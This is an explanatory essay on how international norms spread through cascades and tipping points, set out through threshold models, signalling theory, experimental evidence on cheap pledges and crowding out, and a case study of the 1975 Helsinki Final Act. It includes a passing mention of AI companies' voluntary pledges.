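# Low-cost commitments and norm cascades in international relations

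## How international norms spread and what a tipping point is

In international relations, a norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind, such as states, should behave. Some norms are legally binding, such as the rule that armies must not attack medical personnel. Others rest on declarations, joint statements and voluntary pledges that no court can enforce. Governments make many such pledges, and AI companies have recently begun to make them too. These pledges are often low-cost commitments, which means they require little or no change to the makers' plans at the time they are made. For example, a government that owns no landmines gives up nothing when it promises never to lay them.

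One influential theory holds that international norms spread largely by imitation, and that once enough states have accepted a norm, others follow quickly, even where nobody at home is demanding it. Scholars call this fast phase a norm cascade. The tipping point is the number or kind of adopters after which the cascade begins. If the theory is right, even early pledges that require nothing of a government at signing may matter, because they help bring the tipping point closer. This gives a reason to think that such a pledge can lead to restraint that binds the government years later, when keeping the promise has become difficult.

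### The life cycle of a norm

The standard version of the theory is the norm life cycle, which Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) set out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They generalized it from earlier case studies and illustrated it mainly with women's suffrage and the laws of war. The cycle has three stages, each with its own actors, motives and mechanisms.

| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Mechanism |
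|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through an organisation | Empathy, altruism, belief in the cause | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialisation through praise, censure, sanctions and incentives |
| Internalisation | Professions, and the officials they train | Near-automatic conformity | Training, repetition and habit |

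A new norm's emergence depends on norm entrepreneurs, the people, groups or governments that campaign for it. One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and through it promoted the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and its other activities can shape what they can promote. At the World Bank, for instance, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

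Before a norm reaches its tipping point, it has usually become part of specific international rules or organisations, which define what counts as a violation and how other states should respond. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this step as common but not necessary, since women's suffrage began to cascade without it.

In the cascade, the pressure comes from outside the country. States that have adopted the norm praise those that conform and censure those that do not, sometimes adding material rewards or sanctions, while campaign networks and international organisations push for ratification and publicise violations. Governments give way because they want other states to regard them as legitimate, which matters partly because their own citizens compare them with foreign governments. They also want to belong to the society of states, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. When enough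 states have adopted the norm, it becomes part of what it means to be a state, or a particular kind of state, such as a liberal or European one.

Internalisation is the stage at which people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Few governments now discuss whether women should vote, for example. Much internalisation happens through professional training, because soldiers, lawyers and economists bring the norms they learned in training to the ministries that employ them.

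### One-third of states, and the states that matter most

The best numbers on how norms spread come from women's suffrage, in a study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan that Finnemore and Sikkink draw on. After the Seneca Falls women's rights convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage. Some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country had adopted it without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but later adopters often faced no such pressure.

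Twenty states were roughly a third of all states in 1930. From this case, a similar count for the 1997 landmine ban, and other studies, Finnemore and Sikkink concluded that norms rarely tip before one-third of states have adopted them. They offered this as a tentative hypothesis, and it should still be treated as one, because both norms cascaded and any norm that becomes nearly universal has to pass one-third on the way. Testing whether that fraction is special would also require a good sample of norms that stalled, some below a third and some above it.

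If the twenty states that had adopted women's suffrage by 1930 were a third of the total, there were about sixty states at the time. By 1950 there were sixty-eight adopters, so some of the later ones must have been new states. Granting women the vote in a country's first constitution is easier than overturning an old rule, as the early adopters did.

Finnemore and Sikkink hypothesize that the tipping point depends on which states adopt a norm as well as how many. They call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its practical aim without that state. France and Britain were critical to banning landmines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state may also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them, and the landmine norm spread even though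 the United States refused to sign the treaty.

The hypothesis's requirement that critical states join is the harder one to meet with pledges that demand little. The states that can make such pledges most easily are usually those with nothing to give up, and they are seldom critical. A campaign could therefore sign up a third of the world's governments without getting any of the states it needs to achieve its purpose.

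### Why a process might tip at all

Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that scholars had evidence of tipping but no theory of why it occurs or when to expect it. Sociologists and economists had developed a candidate theory, the threshold model, in the 1970s. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists a 1992 application of it to international relations by William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg.

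In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considered choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation, in which households leave a neighbourhood once too few of their neighbours share their colour.

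Suppose ten states are deciding whether to sign a pledge, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The state with threshold 0 signs unprompted. Its signature is enough for the state with threshold 1 to sign, those two signatures are enough for the state with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

If the state with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first state still signs, but the process stops there because every other state is waiting for at least two signatures. The change raises the average threshold from 4.5 to 4.6 and reduces the number of signatories from ten to one.

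The same reasoning can be written in symbols. Let F(x) be the number of states with a threshold of x or less, and let r(t) be the number that have signed by round t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and signing stops when F(r) = r. In the first group F(1) = 2, so one signature leads to a second, but in the second group F(1) = 1, so no other state signs. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for a full cascade among N actors: at every level L from 0 to N − 1, more than L actors must have a threshold of L or less.

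Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. An observer would infer broad enthusiasm for the pledge if all ten states signed, and worldwide rejection if only one did. Both inferences would be wrong, because the states are almost the same in the two cases. The example also shows how a norm entrepreneur can restart a stalled cascade. In the case with one signatory, a campaigner who persuades one of the two states with threshold 2 to sign early brings the total to two signatures. The other state with threshold 2 then signs, and the cascade continues until all ten have signed.

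Real governments don't follow fixed thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko gave each actor a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the number of participants approaches its threshold, and they allowed actors to drop out again. A little randomness made cascades less likely to stall at a gap in the thresholds, because sooner or later an actor joins before its threshold is reached. The effect was much stronger in large groups, so chance would presumably help a pledge among a few major powers less than one open to every government.

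*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) raises a harder problem for low-cost pledges. It analyses the choice between joining a coalition that restrains itself and staying outside it. In some situations, joining becomes the better choice once enough others have joined, and the new arrangement then holds without enforcement. In others, each actor does better outside however many have joined, although all would be better off if all joined. This is a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, and a state in it has no threshold of participation at which real restraint becomes the better choice.

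Schelling found that a limited coalition can still be worthwhile. He used k for the smallest number of members who gain by restraining themselves together while everyone else carries on. Sometimes k is small, as when shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost. In whaling, the number left outside the coalition is crucial, because if enough crews hunt without limit, no group of whalers can gain by restraining itself. Schelling's k is close to the idea of critical states, and in *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther formally define a related concept, the smallest set of actors whose change of choice tips all the rest.

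### An experiment with a committed minority

For a long time, the evidence for tipping points in social conventions came from models and observation, and estimates of the minority needed to change a convention ranged from 10% to 40%. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and randomly divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software randomly paired the members of a group and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know the size of their group.

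Every group soon settled on a single name. The experimenters then introduced confederates who always used a different one. Each of the five trials compared a group in which confederates made up less than 25% of the population with one in which they made up between 25% and 31%. In the groups below 25%, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In all five groups at or above 25%, a majority of the ordinary players switched, and final adoption ranged from 72% to 100%. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one trial, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

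This is good evidence that tipping points exist in coordination among people, but weak evidence about states. The players had no stake in which name won and wanted only to match, so the game belongs to the class in which a new arrangement is self-enforcing. A state that gives up a weapon may be in Schelling's other class. The players were also anonymous equals who met at random, whereas governments know one another, differ enormously in power and choose whom to deal with. Finally, the confederates never wavered because the experimenters had planted them, whereas a government that leads a campaign can lose an election.

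Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. Real conventions may be more entrenched than a name invented a few minutes earlier, so the researchers also tested their model with simulated actors biased towards the established convention. The minority needed to overturn it grew only slightly. But this result comes from a simulation, and the experiment itself included only ten groups, which is a small sample.

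The experimental 25% and Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third measure different things, so they do not confirm each other. The 25% is the share of a population that will hold out for the new convention whatever happens. The one-third is the share of states that have adopted a norm, for whatever reason and however firmly. It can include states that signed because signing required nothing of them, and these are not much like the experiment's confederates, who never give in.

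### Signatures and behaviour

In the naming game, participants followed the new convention by typing the new name, so they could not adopt it without acting on it. Governments, however, often sign pledges without changing their behaviour. Much confusion about norm cascades comes from treating the number of governments that have signed a pledge as evidence that they act differently as a result.

Finnemore and Sikkink define norms separately from behaviour because they want to find out whether norms affect it. They look for evidence of a norm in the justifications that actors give. The landmines in Korea stayed in place, for example, but the United States explained at length why it still needed them. That explanation was evidence that a norm existed, since otherwise there would have been nothing to explain. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025) argue more generally in *Norms, Practices, and Social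 Change in Global Politics* that norms can change without a change in practices, and that practices can shift while a norm's wording stays the same.

Threshold models show how wide the gap between signing and changing behavior can become. A state has a separate threshold for each, and a pledge that demands little lowers only the threshold for signing. Suppose the ten states in the earlier example have signing thresholds of 0 to 9, and thresholds for giving up the weapon of 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. All ten sign, but only one disarms, because each of the others is waiting for at least two states to disarm first. The motives that drive a cascade widen the gap further, because a government that wants legitimacy, esteem or conformity with other states can get much of this from signing alone, at least until someone checks whether it has complied.

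### Criticisms of the life cycle

One complaint about research on norms is that it has mostly studied successes. *How Norms Die* (2014), an essay on torture and assassination in American security policy, observes that the literature has largely presumed progressive change, towards tighter control of what states and individuals do. Finnemore and Sikkink partly answer this complaint. They wrote that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point, and gave the example of the international temperance campaign, which failed to tip even though it was powerful and run by many of the same people as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. They suggest that norms protecting vulnerable people from bodily harm, or promising legal equality, spread more easily than others. Their theory therefore allows for failure, but this does not make the one-third estimate any more reliable.

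Another complaint is that the sequence runs one way and ends at internalisation. Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012) makes this point and describes Ryder McKeown's attempt to extend the cycle to cover norms in retreat. Bernstein and colleagues add that regions and institutions often rework a norm as they adopt it, so the adopted version may differ from the original. Finnemore and Sikkink do allow for some change after the end of the cycle, since an established norm becomes the standard against which newer norms must compete. This accounts for the replacement of one norm by another but does little to explain how a norm weakens when nothing takes its place.

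This weakening is called norm erosion, and it can happen when states violate a norm, reinterpret it or withdraw from it. In an article also titled *How Norms Die*, Fazal and Gunitsky note that scholars have studied how norms arise and spread far more than how they disappear. They suggest that a norm may weaken when states challenge it at the edges rather than attacking it directly. According to Panke and Petersohn, a norm's survival depends first on whether its challengers are stronger than its defenders. If they are, a precise norm in changing surroundings tends to die because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings tends to survive.

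That last finding makes it harder to judge a pledge by how long it has lasted. Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms are more effective. But if vague norms last longer, a loosely worded pledge may endure for decades largely because it has few specific terms to violate.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that the idea of norm death is empirically wrong and theoretically misleading. *How Norms Die* also concedes that reports of a norm's death are often exaggerated, since a norm can lie dormant and revive, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. But a norm may survive many violations without restraining anyone while they are happening, and the value of a pledge depends on that restraint.

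Threshold models can also describe how norms erode. Suppose that all ten states in the first example have signed, and that each stays only while enough others do. If the state with threshold 0 withdraws for its own reasons, the state that needed nine partners has only eight and leaves. The state that needed eight then has seven and leaves too, and this continues until no states remain. A state has internalised the norm if it would stay in regardless of how many others did. Observers cannot tell from a long list of signatories whether that has happened, but they may be able to tell from what other states do after the first serious withdrawal.

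### Three predictions about a cheap pledge

The theory leaves room for three different outcomes.

The hopeful prediction is that a non-binding pledge will harden into law, treaty or verified practice. The norm life cycle suggests how this could happen. Campaigners can quote the pledge, organisations form around it and define what counts as breaking it, and governments that care about their standing find it awkward not to join. If a pledge is hardening, later agreements would build on it and add definitions or inspections, and states would eventually give up things they had or wanted.

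A sceptic would expect an inert pledge, one that changes neither behaviour nor later rules. If each state does better unrestrained whatever the others do, many states can sign without changing their conduct. Signalling theory also supports this view, because a promise that insincere governments can make as easily as sincere ones reveals nothing about their intentions. The signs of an inert pledge are that most members have nothing to give up and that signatories behave as they did before.

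The most pessimistic prediction is crowding out, in which a weak pledge reduces support for a stronger rule. A government that has signed a pledge can tell its critics that it has acted, and opponents of a treaty can offer the pledge as a sensible alternative. Schelling's model contains a related effect, in which a voluntary coalition that grows well beyond its minimum size can leave outsiders so comfortable that they no longer have a reason to organise restraint of their own. One of the hockey players in Schelling's example told *Newsweek* in 1969 that he wore no helmet because the others did not, and that if the league made helmets compulsory they would all wear them and nobody would mind. A voluntary helmet pledge that reduced the pressure on the league to require helmets would have left those players worse off than no pledge at all.

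These outcomes are hard to tell apart while events are unfolding. It took 82 years for the first twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, and an observer ten or twenty years in could reasonably have called the campaign a failure. Crowding out is even harder to establish, because it requires evidence that governments would have accepted a stronger rule if the weaker pledge had not been available.

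## How a cheap pledge could come to bind, and what experiments show

Sceptics about cheap pledges usually draw on signalling theory, which economists developed in the 1970s to explain how people can convince others of things that only they themselves know. A costly signal is an act that an insincere actor would find too expensive, so it gives observers evidence of sincerity. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, whether or not it is sincere. Low-cost pledges are close to cheap talk. A small model with invented numbers shows why sceptics expect so little of them and what would have to change after the signing for such a pledge to restrain anyone.

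### When a signature reveals nothing

Suppose a hundred governments are considering a pledge never to use a certain weapon. Thirty are sincere, meaning they would keep the promise in any case. The other seventy want to keep the option of using the weapon. Signing brings a government approval worth b and takes effort worth c, mostly diplomats' time. If b is 5 and c is 1, every government gains 4 by signing, so all hundred sign. An observer who gave each government a 30% chance of being sincere before the signing has no reason to change that estimate.

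Now add a penalty k for breaking the pledge, and let p be the chance that others catch the government doing it. An insincere government that signs and later breaks its word can expect b − c − pk. It stops signing when this falls below zero, which happens when

pk > b − c.

With these numbers, pk has to exceed 4 to keep insincere governments from signing. If k is 10, a detection chance above 40% is enough. If k is 3, no amount of monitoring will deter them, because they lose less from certain exposure than they gain from approval. Once pk passes 4, only the thirty sincere governments sign, so observers can tell who they are.

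So far, the penalty only keeps insincere governments out of the pledge. Whether it also restrains those that sign depends on g, the loss to an insincere government from giving up the weapon. Suppose g is 8. Before signing, the government weighs the expected penalty, pk, against the 4 it would gain. After signing, it already has the approval and has borne the cost, so it weighs pk against the 8 it would lose by complying. If pk is 2, it signs and breaks its word. If pk is 5, a government that has not signed stays out, but one that signed earlier still breaks the pledge. The earlier signatory complies only if pk exceeds 8.

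The hopeful view of cheap pledges depends heavily on this last case. A government signs when the expected penalty is 2, the penalty then rises to 9, and the government keeps a promise it would never have made had it foreseen the increase. So a cheap pledge can restrain insincere governments that have a lot to lose only if they underestimate, when they sign, how large the penalty for a breach will become. They must also be unable to withdraw at a small loss, since a government that would lose only 3 by withdrawing will do that instead. If g is below 4, no misjudgement is necessary, because the approval outweighs the loss of the weapon, but such a government didn't value the weapon much anyway.

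In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) developed a fuller model in which a second state must decide whether to cooperate with a state that joins an institution. Suppose a reliable state gains 6 from mutual cooperation, an unreliable one gains 2, and either gains 7 by cheating a partner. With no institution, both cheat. An institution that penalizes cheating by 3 reduces the gain from cheating to 4, so the reliable state now cooperates while the unreliable one still cheats. If joining is free, both join and the partner cannot tell them apart. A partner that gains 3 from cooperation and loses 2 when cheated will then cooperate only if it thinks the chance of facing a reliable state is above 2/(3 + 2), or 40%. An entry cost between 4 and 6 lets the partner tell them apart, because only reliable states gain enough to join. Above 6 nobody joins, and below 4 at least some unreliable states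 join.

Even with free entry, some states cooperate when they would otherwise have cheated, although their partners risk being cheated. Martin calls such institutions weak commitments and cites Brett Ashley Leeds's finding that military allies abandon their obligations in wartime about a quarter of the time.

In theory, words alone can also carry information when the speaker and the listener want some of the same things. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives the example of a job applicant who claims flying experience. The employer can partly believe the claim if the job is to fly the plane, since a lie could end in a crash. Trager's model shows that words alone can inform even adversaries. In 1876 Germany told Russia privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality in a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, and Russia took the warning seriously. Threats like this may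 turn the other state hostile, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason not to make them. A promise of restraint rarely carries that danger and is more likely to make other states relax, which an insincere government would want. Trager's argument therefore gives little reason to believe unbacked promises between rivals.

### What cheap words did in experiments

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested how much a signal has to cost before people find it more believable. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults recruited online read about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Quek randomly varied whether the threat cost X nothing, a little (2 out of 10) or a great deal (10 out of 10). Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

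Each participant read about one of four kinds of cost. A sunk cost is one that X has already incurred and cannot recover. A tied-hands cost, such as the penalty k, is one that X incurs only if it backs down. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base, come due over time whatever X does. A reducible cost is also incurred in advance, but X recovers its value by following through.

| Kind of cost | Costless threat | Low cost | High cost |
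|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a low-cost threat was no more credible than a free one. Its average credibility was slightly lower, though chance could explain the difference. A high cost clearly raised credibility when it was sunk or tied X's hands, but the evidence that it did so when paid in instalments was weak. For reducible costs, however, credibility rose by about 0.9 points at each step, from free to low cost and from low to high.

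These results mostly support the sceptics, since a threat with a small cost seems to be no more credible than one with no cost. The exception suggests that a government could make a low-cost pledge more credible by first spending a little on something that makes the promise easier to keep, such as converting a weapons plant to civilian use. This is an extrapolation, because participants judged only threats of war, not promises of restraint. The ratings were also sensitive to wording. Across the four experiments, the average rating of the threat that cost X nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than a high sunk cost produced.

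Free threats still scored well above zero, and Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, found that such threats can change what people do when money is at stake. In their laboratory game, a defender faced eight challengers in turn. Each challenger knew there was a one-in-three chance that the defender preferred to fight, and could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers. Standard theory predicts that free threats will make no difference, because every defender has a reason to send one. The subjects first played without messages, then played again with the defender sending each challenger a private message about whether the defender would fight.

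In the first round, 83% of challengers entered when there were no messages, but only 38% did after receiving a threat. Defenders who had a financial reason to give way were also about 16% more likely to fight in the first round when they could make threats, although this was a borderline result from 16 people. The deterrent effect disappeared after the second round, when challengers could judge the defender by past behavior.

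The experiment was small, with 16 students playing the challengers. Everyone played without messages first, so practice may explain part of the change, though Tingley and Walter doubt that it explains most of it. If the finding applies to governments, words should matter most when there is little else to judge by, such as when a government is new or nobody has yet used a technology in war. Established military powers have long records that other states can compare with their promises.

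Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026), in *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, studied promises to cooperate, which are closer to a pledge. They recruited 3,003 people in the United States for an online game in which five players in a row choose to pass or take. If all five pass, each earns 30 points. A player who takes ends the game and earns ten points times their place in the line, while everyone else gets 5. The fifth player earns 50 by taking and only 30 by passing, so a selfish fifth player takes. A selfish fourth player expects this and takes first. By the same reasoning, a selfish first player takes immediately. Depending on the condition, the second to fifth players could send the player before them a non-binding promise.

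| Condition | Promised to pass | Kept that promise | Passed, all players | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | n/a | n/a | 61% | 7.2% |
| Compulsory and free | 81% | 78% | 69% | 14.6% |
| Optional and free | about 60% | 81% | 64% | 10.4% |
| Optional, for a 5-point fee | 27% | 82% | 60% | 7.6% |

Only compulsory promises raised cooperation significantly above the level without promises. Contrary to Casal and colleagues' prediction, people did not trust a promise more when the sender had paid to make it. The fee discouraged people from promising, but senders kept paid promises about as often as free ones, which does not fit the signalling model well. A likely reason is that most people who promised meant it, so the fee had few insincere players to screen out.

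The high rates of promise-keeping are weaker evidence that promises bind than the eight-point difference between the compulsory condition and the one without promises. People who promised to pass may have been planning to pass anyway, whereas the researchers decided which condition each person faced. Eight points is a modest effect, and the fifth player gained only £1 by breaking a promise to a stranger. Governments often have far more to gain, and the leaders tempted to break a promise may not be the ones who made it. Nobody can compel every government to take a position, but a campaign can publish the names of those that have not answered. In the optional and free condition, players who stayed silent passed only 39% of the time, so silence was some evidence that a player would not pass.

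### How a breach can become more expensive after signing

Rhetorical entrapment raises k without any change in the rules. It happens when others hold a government to earlier words that it cannot openly disown without embarrassment. Schimmelfennig (2001), in *The Community Trap*, used it to explain why the European Union agreed to consider admitting the countries of Central and Eastern Europe. When the EU had twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early commitment. Poorer members feared losing subsidies, and the candidates had little leverage. Most candidates did 40 to 65% of their trade with the EU, while the region accounted for no more than about 5% of EU members' external trade. Based on interests and bargaining power alone, Schimmelfennig would have expected the candidates to get only a trade association. Yet in 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten of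 them.

Schimmelfennig argues that the candidates and their allies used the members' own language against them. European leaders had long justified integration as a project for all of Europe's liberal democracies. Supporters of enlargement pointed out that the policy towards the East fitted this justification badly, and reluctant governments could not openly object without damaging their credibility as members. They still bargained hard over the reforms that enlargement would require.

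Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson argued in 2007 that this kind of pressure can work without persuading anyone, as long as the opponent runs out of replies that the public would accept. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc used the Helsinki Final Act this way, and campaigners against cluster munitions used Britain's humanitarian statements the same way.

Entrapment needs an audience whose opinion the government values. The EU is a favourable setting because its members claim a common identity and meet constantly. *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, uses the example of Ukraine, which applied to join five days after Russia's invasion began. President Zelenskyy pressed for a public answer on whether the Netherlands saw no place for Ukraine in the EU, which made it harder to refuse quietly. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international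 order in crisis* found strong overall support for Schimmelfennig's theory, but warned that its limits need closer study as populist and non-liberal forces gain ground. For a government whose supporters enjoy seeing it defy foreign critics, k may be close to zero or even negative.

Voters at home can also punish a government for breaking a pledge. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, tested this with the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each country sets its own target and faces no formal penalty for missing it. In late 2018 they asked 2,230 American adults to imagine that in 2021 their government had either joined and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25% within ten years, or refused to join. Respondents then chose between a 25% cut, which would raise the average household's energy bill by $32 a month, and a 10% cut, which would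 raise it by $10.

Without the pledge, 36% preferred the 25% cut to the 10% cut, and with it 65% did. Support for the 25% cut over doing nothing rose from 64% to 78%. Among Republicans it went from 46% to 66%, a larger rise than among Democrats. In a second experiment with 1,574 people, the researchers varied the price of the 25% cut. At $32 and $64 a month, the pledge raised support for it over the 10% cut from a minority to a majority. At $128, the pledge raised support from 19% to 45%.

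This is the best experimental evidence here that a government can suffer politically at home for breaking a pledge that carries no penalties, but the design probably exaggerates the effect. Respondents read an explicit statement of which policies would honour the pledge and which would violate it, whereas in real politics somebody has to make that point and voters have to hear it. The comparison group also read about a government that had openly refused to pledge, rather than one that had said nothing. The experiments measured opinions about an imagined future, so they cannot show whether a real government would have changed its policy.

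Recurring review meetings mainly raise p. If each meeting independently has a 20% chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one of n meetings exposes it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% for three meetings and 83% for eight. With k at 10, the expected penalty rises from 2 for one meeting to 4.9 for three and 8.3 for eight. In the earlier example, that increase is enough to make a government keep a pledge it would otherwise break. Reviews can also strengthen the pledge itself, as under the Paris Agreement, which lets members start with a modest target and raise it later.

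Other states may also react to a breach. Andrew Guzman's influential account of international law treats a state's reputation as collateral. A state that breaks its commitments loses that reputation and becomes a less attractive treaty partner. Guzman thought this loss too small to restrain states on questions of war and arms. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, replies that breaking a security commitment can also bring hostile alliances, rearmament by rivals and the loss of informal cooperation. A written commitment defines a breach in advance, which helps other states agree that one has occurred and respond together. Rachel Brewster is more doubtful, partly because a new government can repair the reputation its predecessor damaged.

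Blandford was writing about legal obligations, and a non-binding pledge presumably marks a less clear line. Vague wording makes the line even less clear and also lowers p, because a government can usually deny breaking a vague promise.

The most dependable way to raise k is to turn the pledge into law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that governments often choose soft law, commitments that are less binding, less precise or without a body to interpret them, because it is easier to negotiate and leaves them freer. They also noted that soft law can be a step towards hard law. Once legislators have copied a pledge's wording into a statute, as has happened with some AI companies' promises, a court or regulator can penalise even an actor that feels no embarrassment. It is hard to know how much the pledge contributes to this, since the law might have come anyway with different wording.

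### Would the signatories have done it anyway?

In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most of their treaties largely because they sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. This selection problem is worst for pledges that require the least. If eighty states sign a ban on a weapon, and seventy-six never owned it while four quietly keep theirs, the compliance rate is 95% but the pledge has not disarmed anyone.

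Statistical work has found this pattern in at least one important agreement. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty agree to avoid certain restrictions on currency payments. As Martin recounts, Beth Simmons found that mainly the states that could comply easily did so. Jana von Stein then modelled the decision to accept the article and concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain states. Martin also cites Yoram Haftel's study of investment treaties, which found that foreign investment responded to treaties that both countries had ratified but not to those they had only signed.

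A commitment can be useful even if it only selects states that would have complied anyway. If joining is hard enough to deter states that would not comply, outsiders can use membership to judge whom to trust. A low-cost pledge lacks this advantage because almost any state can easily sign it. Evidence that such a pledge restrains governments therefore has to come from states that had something to give up and gave it up after signing, preferably when similar states that did not sign kept theirs.

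### When a weak pledge replaces a stronger rule

Selection would mean that a pledge has no effect, but crowding out would make it harmful. Tingley and Tomz found signs of crowding out in a third experiment, in which they told 1,248 people that the government had pledged a cut of either 10% or 30%. The table shows the share of respondents in this experiment and the first who preferred the first policy in each pair.

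| Government's pledge | 25% cut over no action | 25% cut over 10% cut | 10% cut over no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to pledge | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| 25% | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| 30% | 69% | 57% | 71% |

Tingley and Tomz conclude that pledging too much and pledging too little both backfired, but pledging too little reduced support for a 25% cut more. The 30% pledge produced less support for that cut than a 25% pledge did, because neither policy on offer would have honoured it. Even so, far more people preferred the 25% cut to the 10% cut after a 30% pledge than after a refusal to pledge. The 10% pledge lowered the share who preferred the 25% cut to 28%, below the level with no pledge, but it made people more willing to do something rather than nothing. A weak pledge like this one therefore helps if the realistic alternative is no action, but gets in the way if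 a larger cut is within reach.

Companies can exploit this. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled a firm that faces both activists and a possible regulator. The firm regulates itself to head off public regulation when a regulator is present. Without one, being able to self-regulate hurts the firm, because activists can use a boycott to push it into doing so.

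*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used experiments with American voters, activists and government officials to test whether the tactic works. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stringent government regulation. This evidence is more persuasive than a survey of the public alone because it includes people who write rules or campaign for them. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The number of signatories may therefore be a poor measure of a pledge's success, since a weak pledge that everybody signs may be the most effective at reducing demand for something better.

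The finding applies more directly to companies than to states. A legislature can regulate an industry without its consent, so firms have reason to try to prevent a stronger rule. Governments have no such authority above them, and a strong treaty binds only those that join it.

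## The Helsinki Final Act: a human rights pledge the Soviet Union thought harmless

On 1 August 1975, the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a statement of how they intended to treat one another and their own citizens. It concluded the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which included the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania and Andorra. Soviet leaders had wanted the conference for years because they hoped it would confirm the borders and governments that emerged in Eastern Europe after the Second World War. In exchange, they made promises about human rights that few people on either side expected them to keep. Breaking those promises later became embarrassing, so the Final Act is a good test of the idea that a pledge that is easy to make can cause problems for a government after it signs.

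### What the 35 states signed

Diplomats divided the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) into "baskets". The first dealt with security and opened with ten principles, the second covered trade and science, and the third covered contacts between people, information, culture and education. In Principle III, the states agreed to regard one another's frontiers as inviolable, which gave Soviet leaders much of what they wanted. Principle VI, on non-intervention in internal affairs, seemed to protect them from foreign criticism. But under Principle VII, all 35 states promised to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. They also confirmed the individual's right to know and act upon these rights.

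The third basket was more specific but used softer verbs, so a government could do very little and still claim to be keeping most of its promises. Governments would "examine favourably" requests to leave or enter a country in order to marry a foreigner. They would reconsider rejected applications for family reunification at reasonably short intervals, and charge fees only for successful ones. They intended to simplify exit procedures "gradually", and made it their aim to let foreign newspapers circulate more widely.

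The Final Act was not a treaty, and the states declared in its text that it was not eligible for registration as one under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter. No court could enforce it, and it set no penalty for a breach. Two clauses that attracted less notice proved important. Each government promised to publish the full text and make it known as widely as possible, and all agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they were carrying it out.

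### What Soviet leaders expected

The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, called for a conference in March 1969, seven months after its troops had invaded Czechoslovakia. *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, Bürgisser and Zala's 2026 edition of 104 diplomatic documents, traces how the plan changed during the negotiations. The Soviet government had hoped for a short declaration and a permanent European security body. It got neither, partly because the conference worked by consensus and partly because the Soviets were in a hurry. Western governments knew that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted a grand closing summit, so they delayed agreeing to a date while pressing for concessions. During the preparatory talks, Soviet delegates defended their domestic policies against criticism from Liechtenstein.

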